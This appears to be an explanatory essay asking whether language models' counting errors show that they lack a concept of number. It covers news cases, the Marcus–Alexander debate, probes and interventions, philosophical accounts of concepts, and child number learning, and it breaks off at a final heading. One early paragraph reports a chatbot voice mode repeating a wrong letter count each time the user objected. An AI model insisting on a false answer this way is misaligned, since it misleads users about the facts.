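# Do a language model's wrong answers show that it lacks a concept? Counting errors, probes and interventions

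## How wrong answers came to be read as missing concepts

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, is a neural network trained on an enormous amount of writing to take in text and produce text one short piece at a time. These models do well at many hard tasks but still sometimes fail to count the letters in a word or the items in a list. Critics have long taken such failures as evidence that a model has learned to put the word "three" where people put it but has no concept of three. Counting is a good way to test that inference because nobody disputes the right answer and researchers have studied the failures by examining what happens inside the models.

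In September 2026, a content creator known as Husk asked ChatGPT's voice mode how many e's are in "seventeen". It answered three, but the word has four. Landymore (2026) reported in *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted* that the voice mode spelled the word out correctly but still answered three, and repeated that answer each time Husk objected. An OpenAI employee later explained that the voice mode was running on an older model, GPT-Live-1, which can pass a question to a stronger model but had not done so here. Dellinger (2026) reported in *OpenAI Just Can’t Beat This TikToker* that GPT-Live-1 had answered "two" when Husk asked it the same question in July.

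Landymore reasonably took the video as a reminder that chatbots still get simple questions wrong. People discussing such errors online often go further and conclude that the models have no concept of counting, only of how people talk about it. Dellinger raised a similar doubt about correct answers. Most models now give the right number of r's in "strawberry", but Dellinger left open whether they know the number or whether developers trained them to give that reply. If both doubts are reasonable, a single right or wrong answer is weak evidence of whether a model has the concept.

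The same argument arose over AI-generated pictures in China in November 2026. Reporters for 上游新闻 (Upstream News), in *生成13个鸡蛋难倒一众AI？* (2026), asked the assistant Doubao for an image of 13 eggs and got 12. When they asked for 14, they got 13. *AI画不对13个鸡蛋”冲上热搜 大模型还需要补哪些短板* (李, 2026) quotes Wang Jinqiao of the Chinese Academy of Sciences as saying that current models lack a precise link between a number symbol and the quantity of things in a picture. Li Bohan, a computer scientist in Nanjing, described the failure differently in 科技日报 (Science and Technology Daily), *AI集体翻车！“13个鸡蛋”为啥就那么难画？* (2026), saying that understanding "13" and reliably drawing 13 objects are separate things for an image generator.

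Image generators work differently from models that answer in words, so the eggs are weak evidence about language models. 上游新闻 also reported a more relevant counting experiment, in which researchers showed pictures of 10 to 20 objects to an open-source Qwen model that takes in images and answers in text. The model gave the right total 10.0% of the time. When the researchers drew lines dividing each picture into four regions, and still asked only for the total, accuracy rose to 50.4%. Lines on a picture cannot supply a concept of number, so something other than a missing concept must have caused at least part of the original failure.

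### Marcus's test of GPT-2

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus's 2020 essay in The Gradient, *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*, is a well-known early example of inferring from a language model's wrong answers that it lacks a concept. GPT-2 was an OpenAI language model with 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and it was trained on 40 gigabytes of text. Marcus treated it as a test of an old dispute in philosophy. Nativists, Marcus among them, hold that a mind needs built-in structure to deal with things like objects and space. Empiricists in the tradition of John Locke hold that a mind can learn nearly everything from experience. GPT-2 started with almost no built-in knowledge of language or the world, so its successes or failures would be evidence for or against empiricism.

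GPT-2 was trained to continue text, not to answer questions, so Marcus wrote openings for it to finish. Two of them were about number. The first began "I put two trophies on a table, and then add another," and broke off after "the total number is". GPT-2 continued with "is five trophies and I'm like, 'Well, I can live with that, right?" The second began "I have four plates and put one cookie on each" and broke off partway through a sentence about the total number of cookies. GPT-2 continued with "24, 5 as a topping and 2 as the filling".

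Both continuations contain a number where a number belongs. Marcus argued that a system can predict that some number comes next using only the statistics of similar sentences, but that to get three it has to work out what happened on the table. Marcus held that tracking objects and events in this way "lies outside the scope of GPT-2". When Marcus first posted such examples, Facebook's chief AI scientist attributed them to a quirk of numbers, which nobody had specifically trained the network on. Marcus replied with wrong answers about where people had left their keys and what spills from a broken water bottle.

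The essay's sentence about concepts introduces a different set of examples. GPT-2 correctly gave Greek as the language of someone who grew up in Athens, but it gave Creole for Mykonos and English for Hamburg. Marcus argued that GPT-2's answers were unreliable because it lacked "a clear sense of what concepts mean". The trophies and cookies therefore illustrate a general criticism, and number is one case among many.

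Not everyone who tried GPT-2 agreed. One early defence relied on a distinction between the understanding that comes from direct experience and a more abstract understanding that comes from reading alone, such as a person can have of a war without having been there. On this view, GPT-2 had some abstract understanding. When given a sentence in which Indiana Jones ducks to avoid being decapitated and asked what "decapitated" means, it produced several definitions about cutting off or killing, only one of which mentioned a head. It seemed to have most of the concept but not all of it. Critics replied that people who can define a word can usually reason with it too, but that GPT-2's ability to define words was not matched by an ability to reason with them. For example, it could produce a sentence that began in favour of recycling and ended against it. Passing a vocabulary test is therefore weaker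 evidence of understanding in a model than in a schoolchild. The two sides described the model's behaviour in much the same way, and disagreed partly about what "understand" means.

### The exchange of 2022

By June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander had access to an advanced version of OpenAI's GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet*, he reran nine of Marcus's prompts word for word. The model now gave "three" for the trophies and "4" for the cookies. It got between five and seven of the nine right, depending on how strictly one marks them. Alexander also tried a similar example for each prompt, to check whether OpenAI had fixed the published ones by hand, and found no sign that it had. On six more prompts, from an article by Marcus and the researcher Ernest Davis about the original GPT-3, the newer version scored four and a half.

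Alexander blamed some of the remaining errors on the prompts. One prompt said that the speaker grew up in Trenton, New Jersey, and left the model to fill in which language they speak fluently. The model continued with Spanish, an answer Marcus had marked wrong for GPT-2. But Americans seldom mention that they speak fluent English, so Spanish is a sensible continuation. When Alexander reworded the prompt to ask for the person's most likely first language, the model answered English. A system can do worse on one occasion than it is able to, and linguists call this gap the difference between performance and competence.

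In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, Marcus conceded that newer models were more likely to answer any given example correctly, but saw no reason to think that the underlying problem, "a lack of cognitive models of the world", had gone away. Larger training sets give a pattern-matcher more patterns, and since OpenAI kept its training data secret, outsiders could not rule out that it now included the published examples. Davis also objected that Alexander had retested only prompts that the older models got wrong, so he could not have noticed if the newer models did worse on others.

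Davis's objection has some merit, because these models answer partly at random. Suppose a model gets each of a hundred prompts right half the time. If the fifty or so prompts it fails on a first run are tried again, it will get about twenty-five right, although nothing in the model has changed. Davis reran all the article's questions, this time on GPT-3, and found a more modest improvement, with some answers getting worse. Still, chance alone is a poor explanation for the whole change since GPT-2, and Marcus did not claim otherwise.

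Marcus then offered to bet that, given unrestricted access to GPT-4 when it appeared, he and Davis would find plenty of reasoning failures within a day. In a second post on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander declined because he thought they obviously would. He instead put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who scored 73% to GPT-3's 63% (consistent with 11 and 9.5 out of fifteen). The experiment was very small, but one child is enough to illustrate the argument. She got about a quarter of the answers wrong, and nobody would conclude from this that she lacked the faculty for modelling the world. Alexander thought she was running the same processes as an adult, but less well.

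A defender of Marcus can answer that we have far more evidence about the child than her score. She handles plates and cookies all day, and her family can see her keep track of them. The only evidence about GPT-3 was its text. That is a good reason to treat the two sets of errors differently, but it also means that the errors alone were never enough to show a missing concept.

By this point each man had made a prediction that the other accepted. Alexander expected that later models would fix most of the errors on any published list, and Marcus expected that a determined tester would always find new ones. These predictions are compatible, and both held for several years. In July 2025, Alexander announced in Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* that he had won a separate three-year bet on whether image generators would learn to put the right objects in the right places. The winning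 model got all five agreed scenes right, but the same post shows it failing on a more complicated scene that Alexander devised.

Marcus's case would have been much stronger with a type of question that new models answered as badly as old ones, however testers phrased it. Alexander complained that Marcus could not name one. If errors had become rare on a large set of unpublished questions, with new errors counted as well as corrected ones, that would have strengthened Alexander's case. In the second post, Alexander gave a 66% chance that before 2030 a language model would make few or no embarrassing errors of this sort. Alexander also expected the reply that a model that succeeded in this way might, with enough data, be answering every question by something like a giant lookup table.

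The trophy example shows why more answers of the same kind would not have settled the dispute. A model could answer "three" by adding one to two, or by recalling similar sentences that end in "three". It could answer "five" because nothing in it tracks the quantity, or because it arrived at three and lost that result before the output. Telling these cases apart requires examining what the model computes between the question and the answer.

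### From question to answer inside the model

Take a short counting question: "plum plum plum plum. Number of plums:". The next word ought to be "4".

Before the model receives this text, a program cuts it into tokens, the units a model reads and writes, which are often whole words and sometimes pieces of words. A word like "seventeen" may arrive as one or two tokens that don't spell out its letters, which is one common explanation for letter-counting errors. The model looks up each token in a table and replaces it with a vector, a long list of numbers (1,600 of them in the largest GPT-2). GPT-2 also adds a vector that encodes the token's position. Without this second vector, the four plums would all start out identical, assuming each "plum" is a single token.

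These vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 48 of them in the largest GPT-2. Each layer has two parts, attention and an MLP block. Attention brings in information from earlier positions, in proportions that the model computes afresh for each text. The MLP block transforms each position's vector separately. Both parts add their result to the existing vector. If the vector at some position is x, attention adds a vector a, the MLP block takes x + a as input and adds a vector m, and the next layer receives x + a + m. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. The numbers that the model computes along the way are its activations. They change with every text, while the weights stay fixed after training.

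The model has to produce its answer at the last position, the colon. No single plum token carries the information that there are four, so to count them, the model must use attention to combine information from all four positions. It might do this in one step at the colon, or it might build up a tally from plum to plum that attention at the colon then retrieves. The network's design permits either, and only experiments can show which one a trained model uses.

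After the last layer, a final linear map called the output head turns the vector at the colon into a score z_i for every token i in the vocabulary, which has about 50,000 tokens in GPT-2. The probability of token i is exp(z_i) divided by the sum of exp(z_j) over all tokens j. Suppose "4" scores 6, "5" scores 5 and "3" scores 4, and everything else scores too low to matter. The probabilities are then about 67%, 24% and 9%. The software running the model either takes the most probable token or draws one at random according to these probabilities. If it draws, the model will answer "5" about one time in four, even though "4" is more probable. Random drawing also helps explain why The Gradient's examples from GPT-2 varied so much from one trial to the next. The software then appends the chosen token to the text and repeats the computation for the next token.

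This last step is where the description of language models as mere "next-token predictors" comes from. Alexander objected in Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026) that the phrase confuses levels of description, since people are also predictors at some level. In the plum example, the model's task is to predict the next token, but that doesn't determine whether its 48 layers do so by counting.

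Researchers have two main tools for finding out. A probe is a small classifier or regression trained to predict a quantity, here the number of plums, from the model's activations. In an intervention, researchers change activations or weights and observe what happens to the answer. If a model answers "5" but a probe recovers four from its activations, the information was available inside the model when it gave the wrong answer. An intervention can then test whether the answer depended on that information.

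## What it takes to have a concept and not only a word

A wrong answer does not by itself show that a system lacks a concept. The argument that it does has two premises: a system with the concept of number would answer "4" when asked to count a row of four plums, and this system answered "5". The conclusion that the system lacks the concept follows by modus tollens (if P implies Q, and Q is false, then P is false). The second premise is not in doubt, but the first is weak because it is false of people. A bank clerk who certainly has the concept of number will sometimes miscount a stack of notes.

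A critic can repair the premise by saying that a system with the concept would usually answer correctly. That is plausible, but it makes the argument invalid, since a system that is usually right is sometimes wrong. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) calls this weaker version the Robustness Strategy and sets it out in three steps. A model that has some capability should perform robustly on every type of task for which the capability suffices. The model fails on a task of that type. So we should lower our confidence that it has the capability. The last step holds only if the absence of the capability explains the failure better than anything else does. In the paper's example, a student does well on one tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on tests from other instructors. Memorised answers explain that record better than a grasp of arithmetic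 does, whereas a single mistake would not need such an explanation.

A concept of number does not suffice for counting the r's in "strawberry", because whoever counts must also have access to the letters. A model that receives text as tokens can lack that access, and Grzankowski and colleagues liken the resulting errors to a limitation of perception. Similarly, if a person miscounted the letters on a page too far away to read, the error would not show that they lacked a concept of number.

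### How much one error should count

How far confidence should fall depends on how likely the error would be if the system lacked the concept, compared with how likely it would be if the system had it. In symbols, the odds that the concept is absent change like this:

odds after the error = odds before × P(error | no concept) / P(error | concept)

Suppose that a model without the concept would get a question wrong 90% of the time, and that a model with the concept would still get it wrong 60% of the time because the question is awkward. A wrong answer is then 1.5 times as likely from a model without the concept, so if we start from even odds, the odds become 3 to 2 and the probability that the model lacks the concept rises from 50% to 60%. A correct answer is four times as likely from a model with the concept (40% against 10%), so one correct answer would instead raise the probability that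 the model has the concept from 50% to 80%.

Some failures deserve much more weight. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) gives the example of English speakers who know no Mandarin and cannot understand a Mandarin sentence. If they fail 99% of the time and fluent speakers fail 1% of the time, one failure raises the probability that a listener knows no Mandarin from 50% to 99%.

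Several errors are much stronger evidence than one only if they are independent. Ten independent errors on the awkward question would multiply the odds by 1.5 ten times, a combined factor of about 58, and raise the probability that the concept is absent to 98%. But if all ten are letter-counting errors that come from the same tokens, the tenth adds almost no evidence beyond the first. How the tester finds errors also matters, because someone who keeps trying questions until the model gets one wrong will have an error to report whether or not it has the concept. The likelihood ratio for that report is therefore close to 1. Marcus could thus be right that a determined tester would always find new failures, even though those failures were weak evidence that a concept was missing.

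### Competence and performance

How strongly errors suggest that a system lacks a concept therefore depends on how often a system that has the concept would make them anyway. Linguists can think about this using Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence and performance. Native English speakers sometimes say "I swimmed yesterday", and they lose track of sentences with too many nested clauses. Firestone attributes such failures to limits of memory or attention, not to ignorance of how "swim" conjugates or how phrases fit together.

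Developmental psychologists use this distinction to design experiments. Babies drop their favourite toys, which may mean that they don't know things fall or only that they have poor control of their hands. Psychologists therefore measured where infants look, which takes no manual skill. Infants stared longer at objects that floated without support than at objects resting on a surface. The same method can also provide evidence that a competence is missing. Chimpanzees raised around English speakers do not learn to talk, but they may just have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore taught sign language to a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, who learned some words and short phrases but never the syntax. A system that has the competence is less likely to fail once an obstacle is removed, so a failure that remains is stronger evidence that the competence is missing.

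Firestone defines competence as what a system knows, and a sceptic may object that "knows" already assumes a mind. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, avoid the word. They define performance as how closely a system's behaviour meets some standard of success on a task, and competence as the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. They call the assumption that a model's failure always shows a missing competence "auxiliary oversight", and they describe three ways a competent model can fail.

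The first is an auxiliary task demand, something the test requires that is unrelated to the competence being tested. Hu and Frank used two methods to test whether models are sensitive to grammar. In one, they asked the model which of two sentences was better English, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied". In the other, they compared the probabilities the model gave to the two sentences. Models often did better with the second method, because a model can give grammatical sentences higher probability without being able to answer questions about grammar.

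Whether a task demand is auxiliary depends on what the test is meant to measure. Lewis and Mitchell found that models did worse on letter analogies when the alphabet was scrambled, and concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the scrambled version requires counting positions in the alphabet, which models do badly. If that is right, the errors reflect poor counting and don't show that the models can't reason by analogy. But when the test is meant to measure counting, a defender of the models has to attribute the errors to some other demand, such as access to letters.

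A model can also fail because of computational limits. When it answers directly, it passes its input through a fixed number of layers, and theoretical work by Merrill and Sabharwal shows that many problems with a long series of dependent steps cannot be solved in one pass. Writing out the steps removes that limit, much as pen and paper help a student who fails at mental arithmetic. Geiping and colleagues built a model that can repeat part of its internal computation before answering, without writing anything. It had to fill the gap in a sentence about someone who puts glow sticks in jars and has to buy larger jars "because the ___ were too big". After a few repetitions the model favoured "jars". After more repetitions, with the same weights and the same question, it favoured the correct answer, "glow sticks".

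The last source of error is mechanistic interference, in which one process in the network disrupts another. Nanda and colleagues trained a small network on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. The network developed a general method for solving these problems while it still had memorised answers from its training examples. Until later training removed them, the memorised answers interfered with its performance on new problems, so the network got sums wrong although it already had a method for getting them right.

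If any failure can be blamed on some unspecified obstacle, no amount of failure could show that a competence is missing. Excusing errors this way therefore requires separate evidence that an obstacle exists, and Millière and Rathkopf think the most direct way to get it is to look inside the model. There must also be limits on what counts as "ideal conditions". Giving a student pen and paper may reveal that she can multiply, but giving her a calculator would not. Similarly, a model that writes and runs a program to count the plums shows that it can program, which is a different competence from counting them itself.

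### Four standards for having a concept

Something that counts reliably may still lack a concept of number. A turnstile counts the people who pass through it, but hardly anyone would say it has the concept. Philosophers disagree about what else is necessary, and the disagreement matters most for a model that gets the count right internally but gives the wrong answer, like the plum model that answers "5" while a probe recovers four from its activations.

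On one family of views, having a concept is a matter of use and inference. To have the concept of four is to apply "four" to the right collections and to draw the right conclusions, for example that four is more than three and that four plums are enough to put one on each of four plates. The philosopher Gareth Evans added a requirement of generality: someone who can think that a is F, and who also has the concept of being G, must be able to think that a is G. A person who can think that there are four plums and that there are five bells can also think that there are five plums. Systematicity is a closely related property of language. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) gives the example that any speaker who understands "Jerry loves Paul" can understand "Paul loves Jerry".

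A system that can only recite does not meet this standard. Neither does a small child who can say the number words in order but cannot yet use them to say how many things there are. Some models have a similar gap. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments by Mancoridis and colleagues in which models correctly defined a concept, such as an ABAB rhyme scheme, but then failed to apply it in ways that no person who could define it would. Mancoridis and colleagues called this "Potemkin understanding".

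By the standard of use, the answer "5" counts against the plum model despite the probe result, but the standard applies to a whole pattern of use. If the model correctly answers that there are as many plums as plates, and that one plum will be left after three people have each eaten one, its "5" looks more like a slip. If it gets those questions wrong too, it fails the standard regardless of any probe result.

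A second family of views requires an internal representation. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, the philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposes three criteria for saying that a model's activations represent some property of its input. The activations must carry information about the property. The model must use that information to perform its task. And the activations must be able to misrepresent the property. Information alone is easy to find, since a network's activations carry traces of nearly everything in its input. *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks* (2022) tested networks against criteria based on the philosopher Jerry Fodor's account of concepts. The networks met several of the criteria but failed those about causality.

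The criterion of misrepresentation requires that an internal state can be wrong about what it represents, as a fuel gauge can be wrong about the fuel. Its purpose is to explain errors. Harding imagines a model that wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical because it has taken "waltzes" for a verb. That explanation makes sense only if some internal state has the function of marking words as nouns or verbs and has marked this one incorrectly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) applies the same idea to a small circuit for comparing inputs, which treats two different inputs as the same and therefore gives the wrong label.

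On Harding's account, the plum model's error could have happened in two ways. The activations may represent four correctly while the later layers mishandle it, as the probe result suggests. Or the activations that the later layers rely on may represent five, in which case the probe has found a representation of four that plays no part in the answer. The wrong answer is compatible with a representation of number in both cases, and in the second the error comes from representing the wrong number.

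Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives a similar list but leaves out misrepresentation. For Yetman, an internal state represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal part in that behaviour. Yetman measures information as how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another: I(X,Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), where H is entropy, the average surprise. The behaviour has to be robust but need not be successful. For example, someone who reads a map of Toronto upside down is still using a map, though they will reliably get lost.

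A model that always answers one too many is wrong every time, so a strict standard of correct use would fail it. Yet its answers are as informative as correct ones. If the true count is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 8, our uncertainty about it is 3 bits, and the model's answers remove all 3 because we need only subtract one. The answers could not follow the quantity so exactly unless something in the model tracked it, so Yetman's account gives the more believable result. Yetman leaves open whether such representations amount to concepts. The turnstile suggests that they do not, since it too carries information about the number of people, uses it to set the display and can get it wrong. This is an example of what Grzankowski and colleagues call the specificity problem. A very fine-grained account of a mental state builds in quirks of human psychology and excludes everything else,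 while a very coarse one includes chess computers.

A third standard, tacit knowledge, is stricter than having a single representation but looser than full use. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) adapts it from the philosopher Martin Davies. A system has tacit knowledge of a rule or fact when one internal structure is the common cause of the many answers that depend on it. Budding's example is the location of the Eiffel Tower. A network might have memorised a separate reply to each question about the tower, or it might produce all its replies through one shared mechanism. The two networks could behave identically, but an intervention would distinguish them, because changing the shared mechanism changes every reply, while changing one memorised reply leaves the others as they were. When Meng and colleagues edited a model so that it placed the tower in Berlin, the model then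 mentioned the Brandenburg Gate as being on the way to the tower.

The plum model has tacit knowledge of how many plums there are if its internal four also helps produce its answers to "Are there more than three plums?" and "How many will be left if I eat one?" In that case, the fault is only on the path that leads to the stated total. Some philosophers require more than tacit knowledge for having a concept. Speakers follow rules of syntax that they lack the concepts to state, and they use this tacit knowledge for little besides forming and understanding sentences, whereas they can use beliefs for almost any purpose. This worry goes back to Evans, and Budding sets it aside without claiming to answer it.

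*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) divides understanding into three tiers. A model has conceptual understanding when a single internal feature responds to a thing in its many forms. One example is a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. The feature also affects what the model writes. When researchers forced it to ten times its normal maximum, the model wrote that it was the bridge. State-of-the-world understanding connects such features into facts and keeps track of changes. Principled understanding replaces a collection of memorised facts with a compact procedure that covers them all.

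A model can understand a number at one tier and not at another. It might have a feature that responds to "four", "4" and "quatre", which would be conceptual understanding, but fail to connect it with the plums it is asked to count. Or it might connect them correctly for short rows that resemble its training data but have no general procedure for counting. The plum model's internal representation of four suggests that it made the connection. Beckmann and Queloz also stress that higher mechanisms operate alongside crude heuristics rather than replacing them. The model's "5" could therefore come from a heuristic that overrode a sound count.

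### The case for putting behaviour first

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, doubt that findings from inside a model can support a conclusion this strong. They write about beliefs, desires and intentions, but much of their argument applies to concepts. Researchers list features that beliefs have, look for an internal state with those features, and conclude that the model has beliefs, but other states share most of the same features. For example, people sometimes accept a claim, treating it as good enough to act on, without believing it. Unlike belief, acceptance varies with what is at stake, so telling them apart requires watching someone in many situations. A probe that separates true sentences from false ones is too coarse to distinguish the two. It may not even be detecting truth, since "widely believed by experts" would sort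 most of the same sentences the same way.

They borrow two analogies from neuroscience. The first is that nobody would discover flight by studying an ostrich feather in isolation. The second is that researchers who studied weakly electric fish with signals covering the whole body missed a filtering mechanism, because the fish use such signals mainly to communicate. The mechanism was found only after observations of hunting showed that prey produce signals on a small part of the body.

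The objection applies fully to a careless probe for number. In "plum plum plum plum", the number of plums is also the number of words, so a probe that seems to recover the count might be recovering the length of the text. Longer lists that mix plums with pears would separate the two. This supports Friedman and Duede's demand for variety, but as a way to improve the probe rather than a reason to abandon it. Their example of belief and acceptance is also harder than counting, because those states differ in how they respond to stakes, whereas a count of plums has a correct value that a researcher can vary at will.

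Behaviour has the same weakness as probes. Budding points out that an image classifier that labels cats and dogs correctly might be using the ears or the pupils, and a picture of a dog with floppy ears and slit pupils would show which. But a network with a shared mechanism and one with enough memorised answers can give the same answers on every test that anyone has time to run. In that case, only an intervention can distinguish them, and even an intervention is partly a behavioural test, because its result is a change in the answers. Van Duijn and colleagues therefore ask for all three kinds of evidence: behaviour that survives changes to the test, an internal state that encodes the relevant variable, and a causal link between the two.

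The dispute is therefore narrower than it seems. Friedman and Duede accept that studying the insides of models is worthwhile, and deny only that it gives the whole account or the largest part of it. On the other side, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that language models meet key conditions of several theories of representation, but find the evidence inconclusive on whether models have the dispositions to act that beliefs and desires require. Both sides would credit the plum model with some grasp of four if it said "5" but fetched four plates, though neither would credit it with the concept if its internal representation of four never affected anything it did.

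They could still disagree about a model whose internal representation of four affects its answers only after researchers have altered it. Someone who puts behaviour first can say that the altered model is a new system and that the old one could not count. Whether this objection holds depends on what the alteration adds. If researchers retrain the model on thousands of counting problems, the ability may well come from the retraining. But if they make one small change that is the same for every input, and the model then answers correctly for rows of three, four and seven, the change cannot have supplied the three different totals, so the model must already have been computing them.

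## Evidence from children and from people without number words

Developmental psychologists have closely studied small children who can recite number words but cannot yet use them. Sarnecka, Goldman and Slusser (2015) describe children who correctly count a row of ten apples but grab a handful when someone asks them for a particular number. These children know the words and their order, and they point at one thing per word, but they have not yet connected the words with cardinality, the number of items in a collection.

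### Children who can recite to ten

Psychologists detect this gap with a test called Give-N. *How Counting Represents Number* (Sarnecka and Carey, 2008) used a version in which an experimenter put a dinosaur puppet and 15 plastic lemons on a table and asked the child to give the dinosaur one lemon, then three. After each response the experimenter asked a question such as "Is that three?" so that the child could correct a mistake. If the child gave N lemons correctly, the experimenter next asked for N+1, and if not, for N−1. Giving three lemons when asked for five counted against a child's knowledge of "three" as well as "five", because otherwise a child who always handed over three would seem to know what "three" means.

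In the early 1990s, Karen Wynn found that children usually learn the first few number words one at a time. A "one-knower" gives one object when asked for one, and an arbitrary larger number when asked for any other number. Some months later she learns "two", and later still "three". Researchers call children at these stages subset-knowers. After "three" or "four", children seem to learn the rest of their number words all at once, and nobody has found a stage at which they know "five" but not "six". The order is the same in children who speak Russian, Japanese or Mandarin. The timing is less certain. A 2021 study by Rousselle and Vossius, listed in FORRT's replication database under *Children's acquisition of the number words and the counting system*, found that the learning took far longer than Wynn assumed.

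Sarnecka and Carey tested 73 children aged between two years ten months and four years three months. All but two could recite to ten, yet 37 were subset-knowers. In another task, the experimenter counted aloud the vegetables in a picture the child couldn't see, then asked how many there were. Of the 31 subset-knowers who took this test, 19 got both trials right. They had learned that the answer to "how many?" is the last word of the count, without knowing that this word describes the whole collection. So correct answers to "how many?" are weak evidence that a child understands counting.

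Two further tasks tested what the more advanced children had learned. In one, the experimenter put five toy bears on each of two plates, moved one bear from one plate to the other, and asked which plate now had six. In the other, the experimenter put four toy frogs in a box, added one or two more, and asked whether there were now five or six. Only the children who had passed Give-N at every number did better than chance on both tasks. Sarnecka and Carey concluded that these children had worked out the successor function, S(n) = n + 1, which means that the next word in the list stands for exactly one more item. These children still made many mistakes, so they may not have fully understood it.

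### Missing principles or clumsy execution?

In 1978 the psychologists Rochel Gelman and C. R. Gallistel proposed that children understand counting much earlier than their mistakes suggest. They set out five principles:

- **One-to-one:** each item gets exactly one number word.
- **Stable order:** the words come in the same order every time.
- **Cardinality:** the last word gives the number of items in the whole collection.
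- **Abstraction:** one can count any collection, whatever it contains.
- **Order irrelevance:** it makes no difference which item one counts first.

Gelman and Gallistel argued that these principles are innate and guide children as they learn the number words. Some of the children they observed always counted "one, three, four, six", using the wrong list but in a stable order, and a few counted with the alphabet. On this view, a child who skips an apple while counting may still have the principles.

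This is the distinction between competence and performance again, and its defenders named specific obstacles to performance. In Give-N, a child has to remember the target number while she counts and assembles the set. "How many?" is also an odd question to ask someone who has just counted aloud. When Gelman asked undergraduates how many blocks were in front of them, all of them counted the 18 blocks, but only one repeated the last number word. When asked again, they were puzzled, and some recounted.

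Le Corre, Van de Walle and colleagues (2006), in *Re-visiting the competence/performance debate in the acquisition of the counting principles*, tested the defence that Give-N merely overtaxes children who understand counting. If it does, subset-knowers should do well on an easier task. Fifty children took Give-N and such a task, in which they looked at cards with one to eight stickers while an experimenter asked "What's on this card?" Thirty-three of them were at the same level on both tasks. When one-knowers correctly counted a set of four or more and then stated a total, the total never matched the last word of their count. For children who had passed Give-N, it matched 99% of the time.

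A second experiment, with 37 other children, did not require the children to count. The experimenter asked a Kermit puppet to put six, seven or eight toy elephants in a bin, and the puppet counted them in aloud. It stopped at five when asked for six and went on to nine when asked for eight. The child only had to say whether that was the right number. Children who had passed Give-N were right 88% of the time, while the two groups of subset-knowers scored 53% and 52%, no better than guessing.

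Give-N underestimated a few children. Four who failed it seemed to understand counting on the card task, and six of the 24 subset-knowers judged the puppet correctly on all of their first three trials, where guessing would produce about three such children. But most failures remained after the experimenters removed the obstacles. Some subset-knowers even added objects when asked to fix a set they had counted and found too large. Poor execution is unlikely to explain that, and the results support the view that most of these children did not yet understand what counting is for.

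### Quantities without number words

The opposite case would be someone who grasps quantities but has no words for them. The Pirahã, a small group of hunter-gatherers in the Brazilian Amazon, have no counting system. Gordon (2004), in *Numerical Cognition Without Words*, reported that their language had words only for one, two and many. In his tests, Pirahã adults had to match numbers of objects such as batteries, nuts and sweets, and their accuracy dropped sharply above three (*Can You Count Your Chickens?*, American Scientist).

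However, the coefficient of variation of their answers, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean, stayed constant as the numbers grew. This means that if answers for five objects are typically off by one, answers for ten are typically off by two. People would produce this pattern if they were estimating the target, but not if they were guessing without regard to it.

Frank, Gibson and colleagues (2008) found that the Pirahã have no word for any exact quantity, not even "one". When the number of spools of thread in front of them was going down, speakers used the word that Gordon had translated as "one" for as many as six spools, according to Science News' *Numbers beyond words*. The researchers also showed 14 adults a line of one to ten spools and asked them to lay out a matching line of uninflated balloons. The adults almost always got the number exactly right, but they often made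 mistakes when they had to remember an amount. This evidence suggests that people without number words can recognise when two collections are exactly equal, and that number words help people keep exact amounts in mind.

That result is disputed. Another team later repeated the simplest matching task and found that Pirahã speakers could not consistently match more than three objects, even with nothing to remember. Even success on this task would be evidence of a grasp of exact equality, not of a concept of eight, because someone can put one balloon beside each of eight spools without representing eight.

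The evidence on approximate quantities is clearer. The Mundurukú, another Amazonian people, have no words for numbers above five. In *Exact and Approximate Arithmetic in an Amazonian Indigene Group*, Pica, Lemer and colleagues (2004) found that Mundurukú speakers could compare and add much larger quantities approximately, but failed at exact arithmetic with numbers above four or five. The question of whether the Mundurukú have "the concept of number" therefore has different answers for approximate and exact arithmetic.

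### Where number words get their meaning

Barner (2017), in *Language, procedures, and the non-perceptual origin of number word meanings*, argues that children do not learn "seven" by attaching it to an existing rough sense of quantity. We perceive individual things precisely but quantities only roughly. We can know that a basket holds some definite number of fruits without being able to see which number. On Barner's account, people invented counting to fill this gap, so the meanings of number words do not come from the rough perception.

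Barner thinks children learn small and large numbers in unrelated ways. They learn "one" to about "four" through the same logic that supports grammatical distinctions such as singular and plural. They first use the larger words in a counting routine that they follow without understanding, and they infer its logic only after long practice, by about age six. A child who passes Give-N at four may therefore still not understand the routine, which would fit the many errors on Sarnecka and Carey's frog task.

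An experiment on adults supports the negative part of this account. Sullivan and Barner showed people arrays of dots and told them the largest would contain 75, 350 or 750 dots. It always contained 350. The false information changed people's estimates for arrays of more than about 10 or 12 dots. If one sentence can change which quantity someone calls "sixty", the association between the word and that quantity can hardly give "sixty" its exact meaning. Carey and Barner, in *Ontogenetic Origins of Human Integer Representations*, also reject approximate magnitudes as the foundation of integer concepts, though they give representations of small sets a larger role.

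If Barner is right, lacking eyes and hands does not by itself prevent a language model from learning what "seven" means. A model trained on text meets number words mostly through their relations to each other and their uses in procedures, and Barner argues that the larger number words get their meaning from these relations and uses. It is still unclear whether a model infers the logic of counting or only follows the routine.

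### "How many" and "give N" for language models

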